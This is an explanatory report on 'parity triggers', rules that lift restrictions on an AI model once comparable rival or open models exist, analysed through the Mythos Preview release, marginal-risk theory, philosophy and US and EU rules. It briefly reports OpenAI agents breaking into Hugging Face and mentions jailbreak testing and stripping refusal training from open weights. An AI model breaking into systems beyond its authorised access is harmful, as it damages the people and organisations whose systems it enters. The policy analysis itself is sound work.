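# Ending restrictions on AI capabilities when comparable models appear

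## What it means for a restriction to end when others catch up

A parity trigger is a condition that ends or loosens a restriction on an artificial intelligence (AI) model once a comparable model is available from someone else. Governments and AI companies hold some models back because the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous. For example, a system that finds security holes in software can help both engineers who want to close them and thieves who want to break in. Whoever imposes a restriction must eventually decide when to lift it, and a parity trigger bases that decision on what other developers have built. The restricted model is the model, or the single ability of a model, that the restriction holds back. The comparator is the outside model whose arrival ends the restriction.

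A closed model runs on its developer's computers or a partner's, and users reach it only through that service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights (the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that hold what the model has learned), and anyone can then download, run and modify it. Vetted access is a closed service limited to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, provides this kind of access to security professionals who apply through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has offered three tiers of access since October 2026.

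The capability lag is the time between the first model reaching some level of ability and the first comparator reaching it. Under a parity trigger, the lag determines how long the restriction lasts, which nobody knows when the restriction begins.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, explains that the partners' terms limited them to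 cybersecurity work. A footnote adds that the decision to restrict access did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's standing rules for dangerous models. So the conditions for ending this restriction have to come from the company's announcements, since it was not applying a policy clause written beforehand.

Those conditions concern safeguards. In April, Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted its users to have models of that class eventually, which required safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". In its second *Project Glasswing* post (2026), of 22 May, Anthropic promised a general release once it had developed "the far stronger safeguards we need". On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it admitted about 150 more organisations to the project and repeated the condition, noting that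 neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards yet.

Parity was not among the stated conditions, although Anthropic expected it. The June post forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but Anthropic treated that prospect as a danger to prepare for. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the limited release was meant to let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models became broadly available. Under a parity trigger, the arrival of those models would instead be the reason to give everyone access.

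The restriction, or much of it, ended on 9 June with the public release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on the speed of the change, which came less than three months after Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic now called its safeguards robust enough, one week after writing that it had yet to develop them. In outside testing, a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak (a method of getting past the safeguards across the board), though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic itself judged that this was good enough, and it is hard to tell from outside whether competition hurried that judgement.

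The public also got only part of the model's abilities. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training another model on its outputs to copy its abilities), an older and weaker model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, went only to vetted users. The ability that had caused the alarm in April therefore stayed restricted after the rest of the model went on general sale.

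### Other ways for a restriction to end

The simplest alternative is a fixed term, which ends on a date set in advance regardless of what others build. Computer security has long used fixed terms. By convention, researchers publish a newly found flaw 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. A more recent case is the US executive order of 2 June 2026, which asks companies to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other partners get them. Gold reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that a draft had set the period at 90 days and that many companies wanted a shorter one because models develop so quickly. A fixed term avoids arguments about whether the condition has been met, but it moves the argument to the start, when someone has to choose the length with little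 idea of what the world will look like when the term ends.

A parity trigger contrasts most sharply with what Anthropic promised, which was to end the restriction when safeguards are ready. If those safeguards work, the model on offer is less dangerous than the one the developer held back. When parity ends the restriction, other developers' models have changed, but the restricted model may be exactly as dangerous as before. A rule could combine the two conditions. Requiring only one of them would allow an unguarded model to be released as soon as a comparable rival appeared. Requiring both would keep a well-guarded model off the market until another developer caught up, which seems hard to justify on safety grounds.

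Other restrictions end when an official decides they should. After a US export order cut off access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations once the government approved, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later model. An official can consider unforeseen circumstances, but developers and users cannot plan around a decision if they do not know the grounds for it. Some restrictions have no stated end. In November 2026, Mythos 5.2 was still available only to vetted organisations, and its product page gave no date or condition for wider access.

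These rules all specify when a restriction ends, while most existing thinking about AI restrictions concerns when one should begin. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until it does. A parity trigger adds a second condition to such a rule, ending the restriction if someone else has a comparable model.

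### The six parts of a parity clause

"Restriction" covers several different duties, and a parity trigger could in principle lift any of them. A developer may have to limit who uses a model, as with Mythos Preview. A government may forbid the export of a model's weights. Security duties require the developer to protect the weights from theft, and safeguard duties require it to filter out dangerous requests or train the model to refuse them. The most drastic restriction is a pause, where the developer stops training or deploying a model until protections are ready.

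Whichever duty is at stake, a clause that someone could actually apply needs six parts: a comparator, a measure, a margin, a judge, a delay, and a statement of what lapses. Here is an invented clause for a closed model, R, with strong cyber capabilities:

> The Developer shall give access to Model R only to organisations whose identity and defensive purpose it has verified. This limit ends 60 days after the National Testing Institute publishes a finding that an open-weight model from another developer, given the same tools and budget, completes at least 90 per cent as many tasks as Model R on the Institute's unpublished cyberattack test. The Developer may then offer Model R to any customer through its own service. It shall continue to block requests for working attacks and to protect the weights of Model R from theft.

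The comparator is an open-weight model from another developer, so the company cannot end the restriction by publishing a model of its own. The measure is the unpublished test, run under conditions the clause specifies because a model's score can vary a lot with its tools and prompting. The margin is 90 per cent, and if the missing tenth consists of the hardest attacks, it may contain most of what made R worth restricting. The Institute is the judge. If the clause had not named a judge, the developer would presumably have judged its own case, as Anthropic did with its safeguards.

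The 60-day delay gives defenders time to prepare, and there is some evidence that they would need it. By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. Only the limit on customers lapses after the delay. If the wording had been "this agreement ends", the filters and the protection against theft would have ended too.

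Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments might contain an "escape clause", under which a company could stop adhering if some actor who does not adhere is close to building more capable models. This resembles the parity trigger, with some important differences. It can take effect before the rival model exists, it concerns more capable models, not merely comparable ones, and it releases the company from all the commitments at once. As the Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, the clause doesn't specify how capability would be measured, who would judge it, or whether there would be a delay. Outsiders would find it especially hard to check whether an actor was "close to building" such models.

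Even the longer clause doesn't specify which version "Model R" means, and this matters because developers replace their models every few months. Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2 lists scores on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench of 76.3 per cent for that model, 61.7 per cent for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, and 61 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber, a model from its competitor OpenAI. Each company's scores are based on different tasks, so they cannot establish parity. But if they could, and if the clause accepted closed comparators, GPT-6 Cyber's score would be 99 per cent of Mythos 5.1's, which would end the restriction, but 80 per cent of Mythos 5.2's, which would not. If "Model R" means the developer's latest version, the restriction never ends while the developer stays ahead. If it means the version that prompted the restriction, the restriction on an old model can end while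 its successor remains restricted, which is probably what a sensible drafter would want.

### Open-weight and closed comparators

People who say that "others will soon have it anyway" often fail to distinguish between open and closed models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), for instance, argues that restricting access works only in the immediate short term, because open models lag the frontier by months and closed models, including foreign ones outside US oversight, will also catch up. That forecast may be right, but for a parity trigger, the arrival of a comparable open model means something different from the arrival of a comparable closed one.

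Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, their copies keep working whatever the developer or a government later decides, and the developer can't see how they use the model on private hardware. Anyone with the weights can also undo the model's training to refuse. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from CBS News, quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, as saying that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". Defenders also benefit from this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the guardrails on closed ones had blocked their work. So when an open-weight model matches the restricted one, it is fair to assume that attackers can get the capability and will keep it.

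A competitor's closed model shows that a second company can build a comparable model, but it doesn't show that criminals can use one. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Suppose two companies each restrict a cyber model to vetted defenders and promise to lift the restriction once the other's model is comparable. Both restrictions would end as soon as the models became comparable, even though no attacker had access to either model before then.

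A closed model can also be withdrawn after its release. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers and later redeployed them. If a rival's restriction had ended because Fable 5 was on sale, the rival would have had to decide whether to reimpose it when Fable 5 was suspended. It could have done so for a model offered only through a closed service, with some disruption to customers, but not for a model whose weights it had published.

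Closed models are still relevant comparators. In June, Anthropic feared that other companies would release Mythos-class models without safeguards against misuse. A closed model on general sale without those safeguards would serve an attacker about as well as a downloadable one, at least until its developer noticed and cut the attacker off. A clause that counts closed models therefore has to cover both their test scores and whether the people excluded by the restriction can get the rival model to do what the restriction is meant to prevent.

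## Why a restriction might lose its justification once others have the capability

The case for a parity trigger begins with what a restriction costs. A developer that offers a cyber model only to vetted defenders keeps out thieves, but it also keeps out students, small security firms and independent researchers, most of whom would do no harm with it. In premises, the argument is:

1. A restriction burdens the people it shuts out.
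2. Only the harm that the restriction prevents can justify that burden.
3. Once a comparator exists, anyone who wants to do harm can use the comparator instead, so the restriction prevents little.
4. The restriction should therefore end.

The argument from lost effect reaches its conclusion too quickly. A restriction that prevents only a little harm can still be worth keeping if its burden is small, so someone has to compare the two. Test scores alone also can't establish that the restriction now prevents little harm. A critic could also reject the premise that a restriction is justified only by the harm it prevents, and hold that a developer should not supply a dangerous tool even when refusing prevents nothing.

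One argument is about fairness. Vetted access gives its holders an advantage, since a security consultancy with the restricted model can find flaws that a rival without it will miss. While the restriction keeps the capability from attackers, the rival also benefits because its own systems are safer. Once comparable models are available, the rival loses that extra safety but is still at a disadvantage. The Stimson Center makes the broader political complaint that limited access concentrates AI's economic and political benefits in a few companies and government agencies. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, which is close to arguing that such restrictions should expire.

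The fairness argument for lifting a restriction is weaker when the comparable model is open-weight, because a consultancy excluded from the restricted model can download the open one. The restriction then burdens the consultancy less, just as it protects less against attackers. If vetted users still have a significant advantage, the restricted model must be better or more convenient in some way, and attackers might value that too. Vetting more people, and doing it faster, would also reduce the unfairness and should come before ending vetting.

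### Marginal risk

What the restriction still prevents is the marginal risk of lifting it, meaning the extra expected harm from releasing the model, given what is already available. If A stands for the alternatives people already have, including the comparator, then:

> marginal risk = E(harm | release, A) − E(harm | no release, A)

E is expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. A appears in both terms, so any harm that people would do with the comparator anyway cancels out. The difference can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

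Much of the AI policy work on marginal risk comes from the debate over open-weight models. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), called the marginal risk of these models, compared with closed models or older technology, the critical question and found little evidence on it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) set out six steps for assessing that risk. The assessor first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then estimates the risk that exists without open models and describes the defences already in place. The fourth step is to look for evidence of the risk that open models add. The last two cover how easily society could defend itself against the added risk and which assumptions the assessment depends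 on.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six did not by themselves show any added risk, though this didn't make them wrong. For automated detection of software flaws, they rated the marginal risk of open models as low, because attackers had long used other tools and defenders could use the new models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they rated the marginal risk as considerable. Photoshop could already produce such images, but open image models let people without any skill make them of a specific person.

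The image case is awkward for a parity trigger. Read plainly, "comparable capability" existed before the models did, so restricting them would have prevented little. Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite result because they looked at who could use the tool and how easily. They gave flaw detection a low rating on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption is no longer safe after Mythos Preview, so the rating is poor evidence about the cyber models that developers restrict today.

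The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted marginal risk as its test in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out for the future. NTIA therefore recommended that the government collect evidence on capabilities and risks, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and consider restrictions if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It also recommended tracking how far open models lag behind closed ones in capability, which it calls the "policymaking runway", because restrictions on open weights work best before a capability appears in an open model.

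That supports the premise that restrictions lose their effect, though NTIA was discussing when to start restricting open models. A limit on who may use a closed model can still be enforced after a comparable open model appears, but how much it still achieves is a separate question. NTIA's procedure also places the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) places it on those who want to release. It would allow open release only with credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks, and it rejects precedent as a ground for release. This difference matters a great deal for a parity trigger, because the evidence on marginal risk will often be thin when the comparable model arrives. With thin evidence, the restriction would tend to end under NTIA's approach but stay under the one in *Beyond the Binary*.

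### Why equal capability can still add harm

In a hypothetical case, a developer restricts access to its model, R. A comparable model is already on the market, and R performs nearly as well on every test. The developer wants to know what will happen if it opens R to everyone.

| | Misuse attempts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator only | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| Comparator and R | 130 | 10% | 13 |

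The marginal risk is five successful attacks. The 30 extra attempts would have added 2.4 at the old success rate of 8 per cent, and the higher rate across all 130 attempts adds the other 2.6. If the models were exactly equal and the success rate didn't change, release would still add 2.4 successful attacks.

A model whose restrictions are lifted might draw extra attempts at misuse because it is cheaper, easier to use or better supported than its rival. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, lists three conditions for misuse to stay level when a developer relaxes its protections to match a rival's. Attackers would have to know that the rival model can help them. They would have to be able to switch to it easily, which is doubtful when the rival is an open-weight model that they must run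 themselves. And the two models together would have to be no more useful to an attacker than either alone, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely. Accidental harms, such as those from bad medical advice, also grow with the number of people using a poorly protected model, whatever else is on the market.

Two more invented figures show how much effect the restriction has lost. Two attacks would have succeeded with neither model available, and ten with R alone. The restriction therefore prevented eight successful attacks before the comparator appeared and prevents five now. Someone who looked only at the test scores would conclude that it now prevents almost none.

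The marginal risk of opening R might instead be close to zero if the comparator were free, well known and simple to run, and R were available only through a paid service with good filters. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly describes the added risk as minimal for open models that merely replicate cheap and accessible capabilities. It also warns that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm will follow, because users can later fine-tune a model in ways that weaken its protections. That warning applies to R if its developer publishes the weights, and much less if R stays closed.

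Whether five extra attacks matter depends on what the attacks do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. Preventing the defacement of five websites would hardly justify keeping R from thousands of legitimate users, but preventing attacks that shut down the computers at five hospitals probably would, at least until the hospitals had patched their systems.

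### "If I don't, someone else will"

The argument so far has been only about consequences. A developer that lifts its restriction once others have the capability is relying on an old excuse, that someone else would supply it anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good excuse even when it is true.

In a 1975 paper, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument that if one person doesn't do something, someone else will. The paper's Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that another scientist would do it in his place. Glover observes that a hired killer could say the same.

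Glover treats tiny contributions separately from those that someone else would make instead. To illustrate the tiny ones, he imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each act counts for its fraction of the total, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

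Glover considers the side effects of the scientist's refusal, given that someone else would replace him. By refusing, the scientist might influence his colleagues, and he might find more useful work. Glover also considers spirals, such as a run on a currency, in which each person who stops buying weakens the confidence of the others. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the paper, explains that on Glover's view an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference once all these effects are counted.

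For a single release after parity, Glover's view amounts to a marginal-risk test that also counts side effects. The five extra attacks count in full, however small a share of the world's cybercrime they are, and if the true figure were zero, the developer could release the model. His view is more demanding over a series of releases, because small increments add up and each release may make the next seem more normal. Glover also discusses the danger that if people believe harmful-looking acts are permissible when they make no difference, they will use the idea to rationalise terrible behaviour. One response is to keep the idea secret, but a parity clause announces the permission in advance to companies with a great deal of money at stake.

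Bernard Williams gave a different kind of reply in his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. His example is George, a chemist with small children and no job, who opposes chemical and biological warfare. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches it, and says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. George should accept if only consequences matter. Williams thought this was the wrong way to decide, because it treats George's deepest commitments as one more thing to weigh and makes him as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself.

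A company that has promised not to arm attackers could cite George's case to justify keeping a model restricted after others have comparable models. But his case is about what we can ask of a person with commitments of his own. It is a poor basis for a government to forbid a release, since keeping strangers away from a model doesn't protect anyone's integrity. The argument also leads to the same answer for every release in a series, whether the accumulated harm is trivial or enormous, so it can't be used to decide when the total has become serious.

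Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies, yet together they kill him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act does no harm when considered on its own.

A calculation in the comments on *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post attacking the concept of marginal risk, shows how the presence of other developers reduces the risk that each one adds. In the example, three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first system built determines the outcome, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its developer has made it safe enough. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.28 per cent. With two developers it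 would be 86.4 per cent, so each of the three can truthfully say that it adds less than 3 percentage points. The three marginal risks add up to less than 9 points. If developers were responsible only for their marginal risk, nobody would be responsible for the remaining 80 or so points.

Under Parfit's principle, a release after parity can be wrong even if its marginal risk is zero, if people would have escaped the harm had neither developer released. Some courts reason similarly. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his disease. No single mine could have prevented his disease by taking precautions, but in some jurisdictions each would be liable. The principle seems harsh when applied to a single release, though. If the first developer's model is already on thousands of private computers, the second developer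 cannot remove it. The principle is much more convincing at the start of a series of releases, when developers could still agree to hold back.

Philosophers have since debated whether a single contribution ever makes no difference. Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that when harm comes in steps, an act that will almost certainly change nothing still has a small chance of triggering a whole step, so its expected harm isn't zero. For example, a release with a one in a thousand chance of enabling an attack that kills 5,000 people has an expected toll of five deaths. The marginal risk formula already covers this, for one release or many. Julia Nefsky replied in 2012 that in some cases no single act triggers anything. In 2017 she argued that an act can still help bring about an outcome, as long as the outcome might yet fail to occur for lack of such acts.

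Nefsky's condition may be the most useful idea in this literature for someone drafting a parity clause. Once anyone can download a capability, one more developer's restraint can no longer help keep it out of circulation, although it may still prevent the extra attacks in the example. Restraint can still help keep a more dangerous capability out of circulation if nobody has released it yet. The excuse is therefore much stronger for matching an existing open model than for going slightly beyond it.

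### The drifting baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to a baseline of existing tools. If that baseline is updated as new models are released, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule permits any release that adds no more than five successful attacks, and each new model adds exactly five. After ten releases, successful attacks have risen from 8 to 58, even though every developer complied with the rule and no single release looked alarming.

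*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Chen and Alaga, warns of this pattern and reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that a baseline of existing models could easily let total risk grow exponentially. It is strictest about developers who compare a new open-weight model with their own previous one, since they can't withdraw either model. The forum post adds that a developer can pass such a test despite a large increase in risk by dividing the increase into smaller steps at the same overall pace. It also notes that the limit applies to each company separately, so if ten companies each raise the risk by 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent.

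European transport regulation has a principle that resembles a moving baseline. As Williams and colleagues explain, it requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art. A new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, so a series of systems that each meet the standard doesn't add to the danger. AI models could add to it even if each one met the standard, because a new model usually joins those already in use.

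The objection is weaker when each release only copies what already exists, because each extra developer adds less risk than the one before. In the calculation with three developers, the first adds 72 percentage points of risk, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88. Drift is more serious when each model is slightly more capable than its comparator. If a clause lets a developer release a model 10% more capable than the best one available, ten successive releases at that limit multiply capability by about 2.6. Better defences could offset some of this, but a parity clause doesn't require anyone to build them.

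One reply is to fix the baseline at a particular date. OpenAI, for instance, has measured some biological risks against the tools available in 2021. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does something similar. It first estimates the risk without any use of language models, from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimates what the models add. In the invented example, two attacks would have succeeded without either model. The increase over that baseline is 11 after the first release and 56 after ten, so a rule based on these figures would take the rise into account.

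The other reply is to cap total risk. A cap of 20 successful attacks would allow the first two releases, which bring the count to 18, but not the third.

Accepting either reply means giving up part of the argument from lost effect. After ten releases, the eleventh developer would measure an increase of 61 attacks against a frozen baseline, although it could prevent only five by holding back its model. If the model added nothing at all, the figure would still be 56, and a rule based on that figure would keep the model restricted, burdening the excluded users without preventing any harm. The frozen baseline also becomes harder to estimate over time, since nobody can observe how criminals and defenders would have behaved in 2026 with the tools of 2021.

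A cap requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, a step that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among those with unsolved problems for advanced AI. Someone must also measure the total risk, and Williams and colleagues point out that absolute risk is difficult to quantify when catastrophes are rare and evidence is limited. The allowance must also be divided among developers. If it goes to whoever releases first, a careless developer can leave none for a later one with a safer model. A single company also can't enforce a cap on risks that its competitors create.

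A rule could still use both baselines, for different decisions. The moving baseline is right for deciding whether to lift a particular limit on access, because it measures what that limit still prevents. The frozen baseline measures how much AI has raised the total danger, and a large rise is a reason for governments to restrain all developers at once or to spend more on defence. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, though no developer can do that just by holding back its own model.

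## Clauses in government rules that depend on rival or open models

In January 2025 the US government added a moving baseline to export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled exports of advanced chips and added a new control on AI model weights. Its parity trigger is more detailed than any in the later government rules and proposals discussed here, but no exporter ever had to follow the rule.

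### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of items that exporters may need a licence to send abroad. The rule added category 4E091, which covers the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the count includes both initial training and fine-tuning. In a simple example from the rule's technical notes, each weight needs six operations for each word or word fragment of training data. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion words or word fragments.

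Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. The Bureau would have presumed against granting one, except for 18 allies and partners such as Japan and Germany. Companies based in those places would not have needed a licence if they met security conditions. The rule would have restricted only where the weights could be sent, so foreign customers could still have used the models over the internet.

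The Bureau based the threshold on a judgement about parity. It reasoned that controlling models trained with less computation than the threshold would be ineffective, because such models were available from foreign sources and their weights were stored all over the world. That judgement reflected the market in January 2025, and two notes to 4E091 allowed the control to change as the market changed.

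Note 1 excluded all published weights. The Bureau knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also concluded that, for now, the benefits of open weights to small firms and independent researchers outweighed the risks. As a result, a developer would have needed a licence, and would probably have failed to get one, to send a controlled model's weights to a single company in Brazil, but could have published the same weights for everyone, including that company, without a licence. The rule's security guidelines for data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also state that they do not prevent intentional publication. The exclusion was tolerable while nobody published frontier models, but a single developer could have undermined the control by publishing one.

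Note 2 is the parity trigger, which lifted export controls on closed models that had fallen behind the best published one. The Bureau applied the argument from lost effect, reasoning that nobody who wanted to threaten US security would bother to divert a weaker closed model when they could download a stronger one for free.

### An open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations

Suppose that a developer, in any country, publishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that it is the most capable open model in the world. Under Note 2, a closed model then drops out of the control if it was trained with fewer than N operations, where N is the number needed to train a model as capable as the open one using the most efficient published methods. Capability is measured by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The threshold is therefore N, rather than the 3 × 10²⁶ operations used to train the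 open model.

N could therefore be lower or higher than the open model's own figure:

| How the developer trained the open model | N | Closed models that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| With the most efficient published methods | 3 × 10²⁶ | Those trained with 1 to 3 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Wastefully, when published methods would have needed half as much | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Those trained with 1 to 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
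| With secret methods better than any published one | 5 × 10²⁶ | Those trained with 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ |

In each case the control never covered closed models below 10²⁶, so they are unaffected.

Two hypothetical closed models show a problem with the first row. Model A took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but its developer used them so well that it outperforms the open model. Model B took 4 × 10²⁶ and is worse than the open model. Note 2 excludes A from control and leaves B controlled. The Bureau's explanation, published with the rule, describes the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, which would keep A controlled and exclude B. Model A is the more worrying case, and it is plausible, since the Bureau observed that proprietary advances allowed closed developers to get more capability out of the same computation. Training compute has other weaknesses as a measure of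 capability, but the problem here comes from comparing one model's computation with another model's test results.

Note 2 also provided that N should not fall when algorithms improve. If someone published a method that halved the computation needed to match the open model, closed models that were no longer controlled would stay uncontrolled. This gave exporters certainty. It also let developers train increasingly capable models under the same N as their methods improved, even if nobody published a better open model.

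The rule was stricter about distillation. Suppose model C took only 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but more than a tenth of them were spent training on unpublished data generated by another closed model, which had itself taken 2.5 × 10²⁶. C's developer would have had to add the operations used to train the other model and to generate the data to its own total. The sum is above 3.7 × 10²⁶, so C would have stayed controlled. If the open model had generated the data instead, its training would not have counted.

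The exporter would have supplied the operation count for its own model, but N had to come from elsewhere. The exporter could classify its model using guidance from the Bureau, or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if they had published any. Otherwise it could ask the Bureau for a classification. The open developer's claim to have used 3 × 10²⁶ operations would not have determined N, which depends on how well the open model performs. But Note 2 named no benchmarks, gave no method for combining them, and set no deadline for an official opinion. Some closed models would have become exempt on the day the open model appeared, but their developers could not have known which ones.

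### Models built on open weights

Many companies take an open model and train it further. The Bureau wanted them to be able to do so, and Note 1 therefore also excluded closed models derived from published weights, up to a limit on the extra training. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of N, whichever was higher. (The Bureau's explanation puts the first figure at 2 × 10²⁵. The higher figure is in the text of the control itself, and it is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶, so it is presumably the one the Bureau meant.)

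In the worked case, with N at 3 × 10²⁶, a company could add up to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations to the open model and export the result without a licence. This training could presumably make the model better than the open original, at least at the tasks the company chose. Because the limit is a share of N, each stronger open model would also have increased the amount of private training exempt from the control. A company that wanted to export a strong cyber model might have found this route easier than waiting for an open model to overtake its own.

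For chips, the same rule used a timetable. An approved company outside the listed countries could install a limited amount of computing power in any one country, with the limit set to rise eightfold between the first quarter of 2025 and 2027. The Bureau chose the limits to keep these clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models, and published them in advance so that the industry could plan. If frontier clusters had grown more slowly than the Bureau expected, the timetable would have let buyers catch up. Note 2 avoided this risk because it depended on a model that someone had actually published, but exporters could not have used it to plan three years ahead.

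Neither mechanism was tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the rule as defunct. The Department objected to the burden on American companies and to the ranking of friendly countries into tiers. Those objections have little to do with Note 2, so the rule's end is no evidence about whether the parity trigger would have worked.

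### Commitment 6 of the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a one-sentence parity clause. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Under Commitment 6, signatories agree to protect these models from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A model is exempt from this commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download.

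The reasoning is close to the Bureau's. A thief who can download a better model has little reason to steal a worse one, and a successful theft would put the public in little extra danger. The Code improves on Note 2 in one respect, because it compares the models' capabilities directly. Model B would be exempt, but model A would not, because it outperforms the open model.

The Code does not define "inferior", however. Suppose that a closed model is worse than the best open model at reasoning, coding and mathematics, but better at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. It would be inferior on an average of benchmarks, but a bioterrorist would still have good reason to steal it. The sensible reading is that the open model must be better in every respect that bears on a serious risk. The Code already names four such risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological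 and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Commitment 6 could have explicitly required a comparison on each of them, but it does not.

The clause also lacks most of the other parts it needs to be usable. It sets no test conditions, though a closed model tested with its filters on may look weaker than it would be after a thief switched them off. It doesn't specify who decides whether it applies. Presumably the signatory decides first, and the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models, can disagree. The clause has no waiting period. It also has no procedure for restoring protection if an update to the closed model puts it ahead again, and restoring protection after a theft would be too late.

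Read strictly, both clauses exempt a closed model only if it has fallen behind the open frontier, so a restricted model that an open rival has merely equalled would stay restricted. Commitment 6 requires the closed model to be inferior, and Note 2 requires it to have used fewer operations than a matching model would need. Requiring the open model to be better is safer than requiring exact parity because it leaves some room for inevitable measurement error, although neither text specifies how much.

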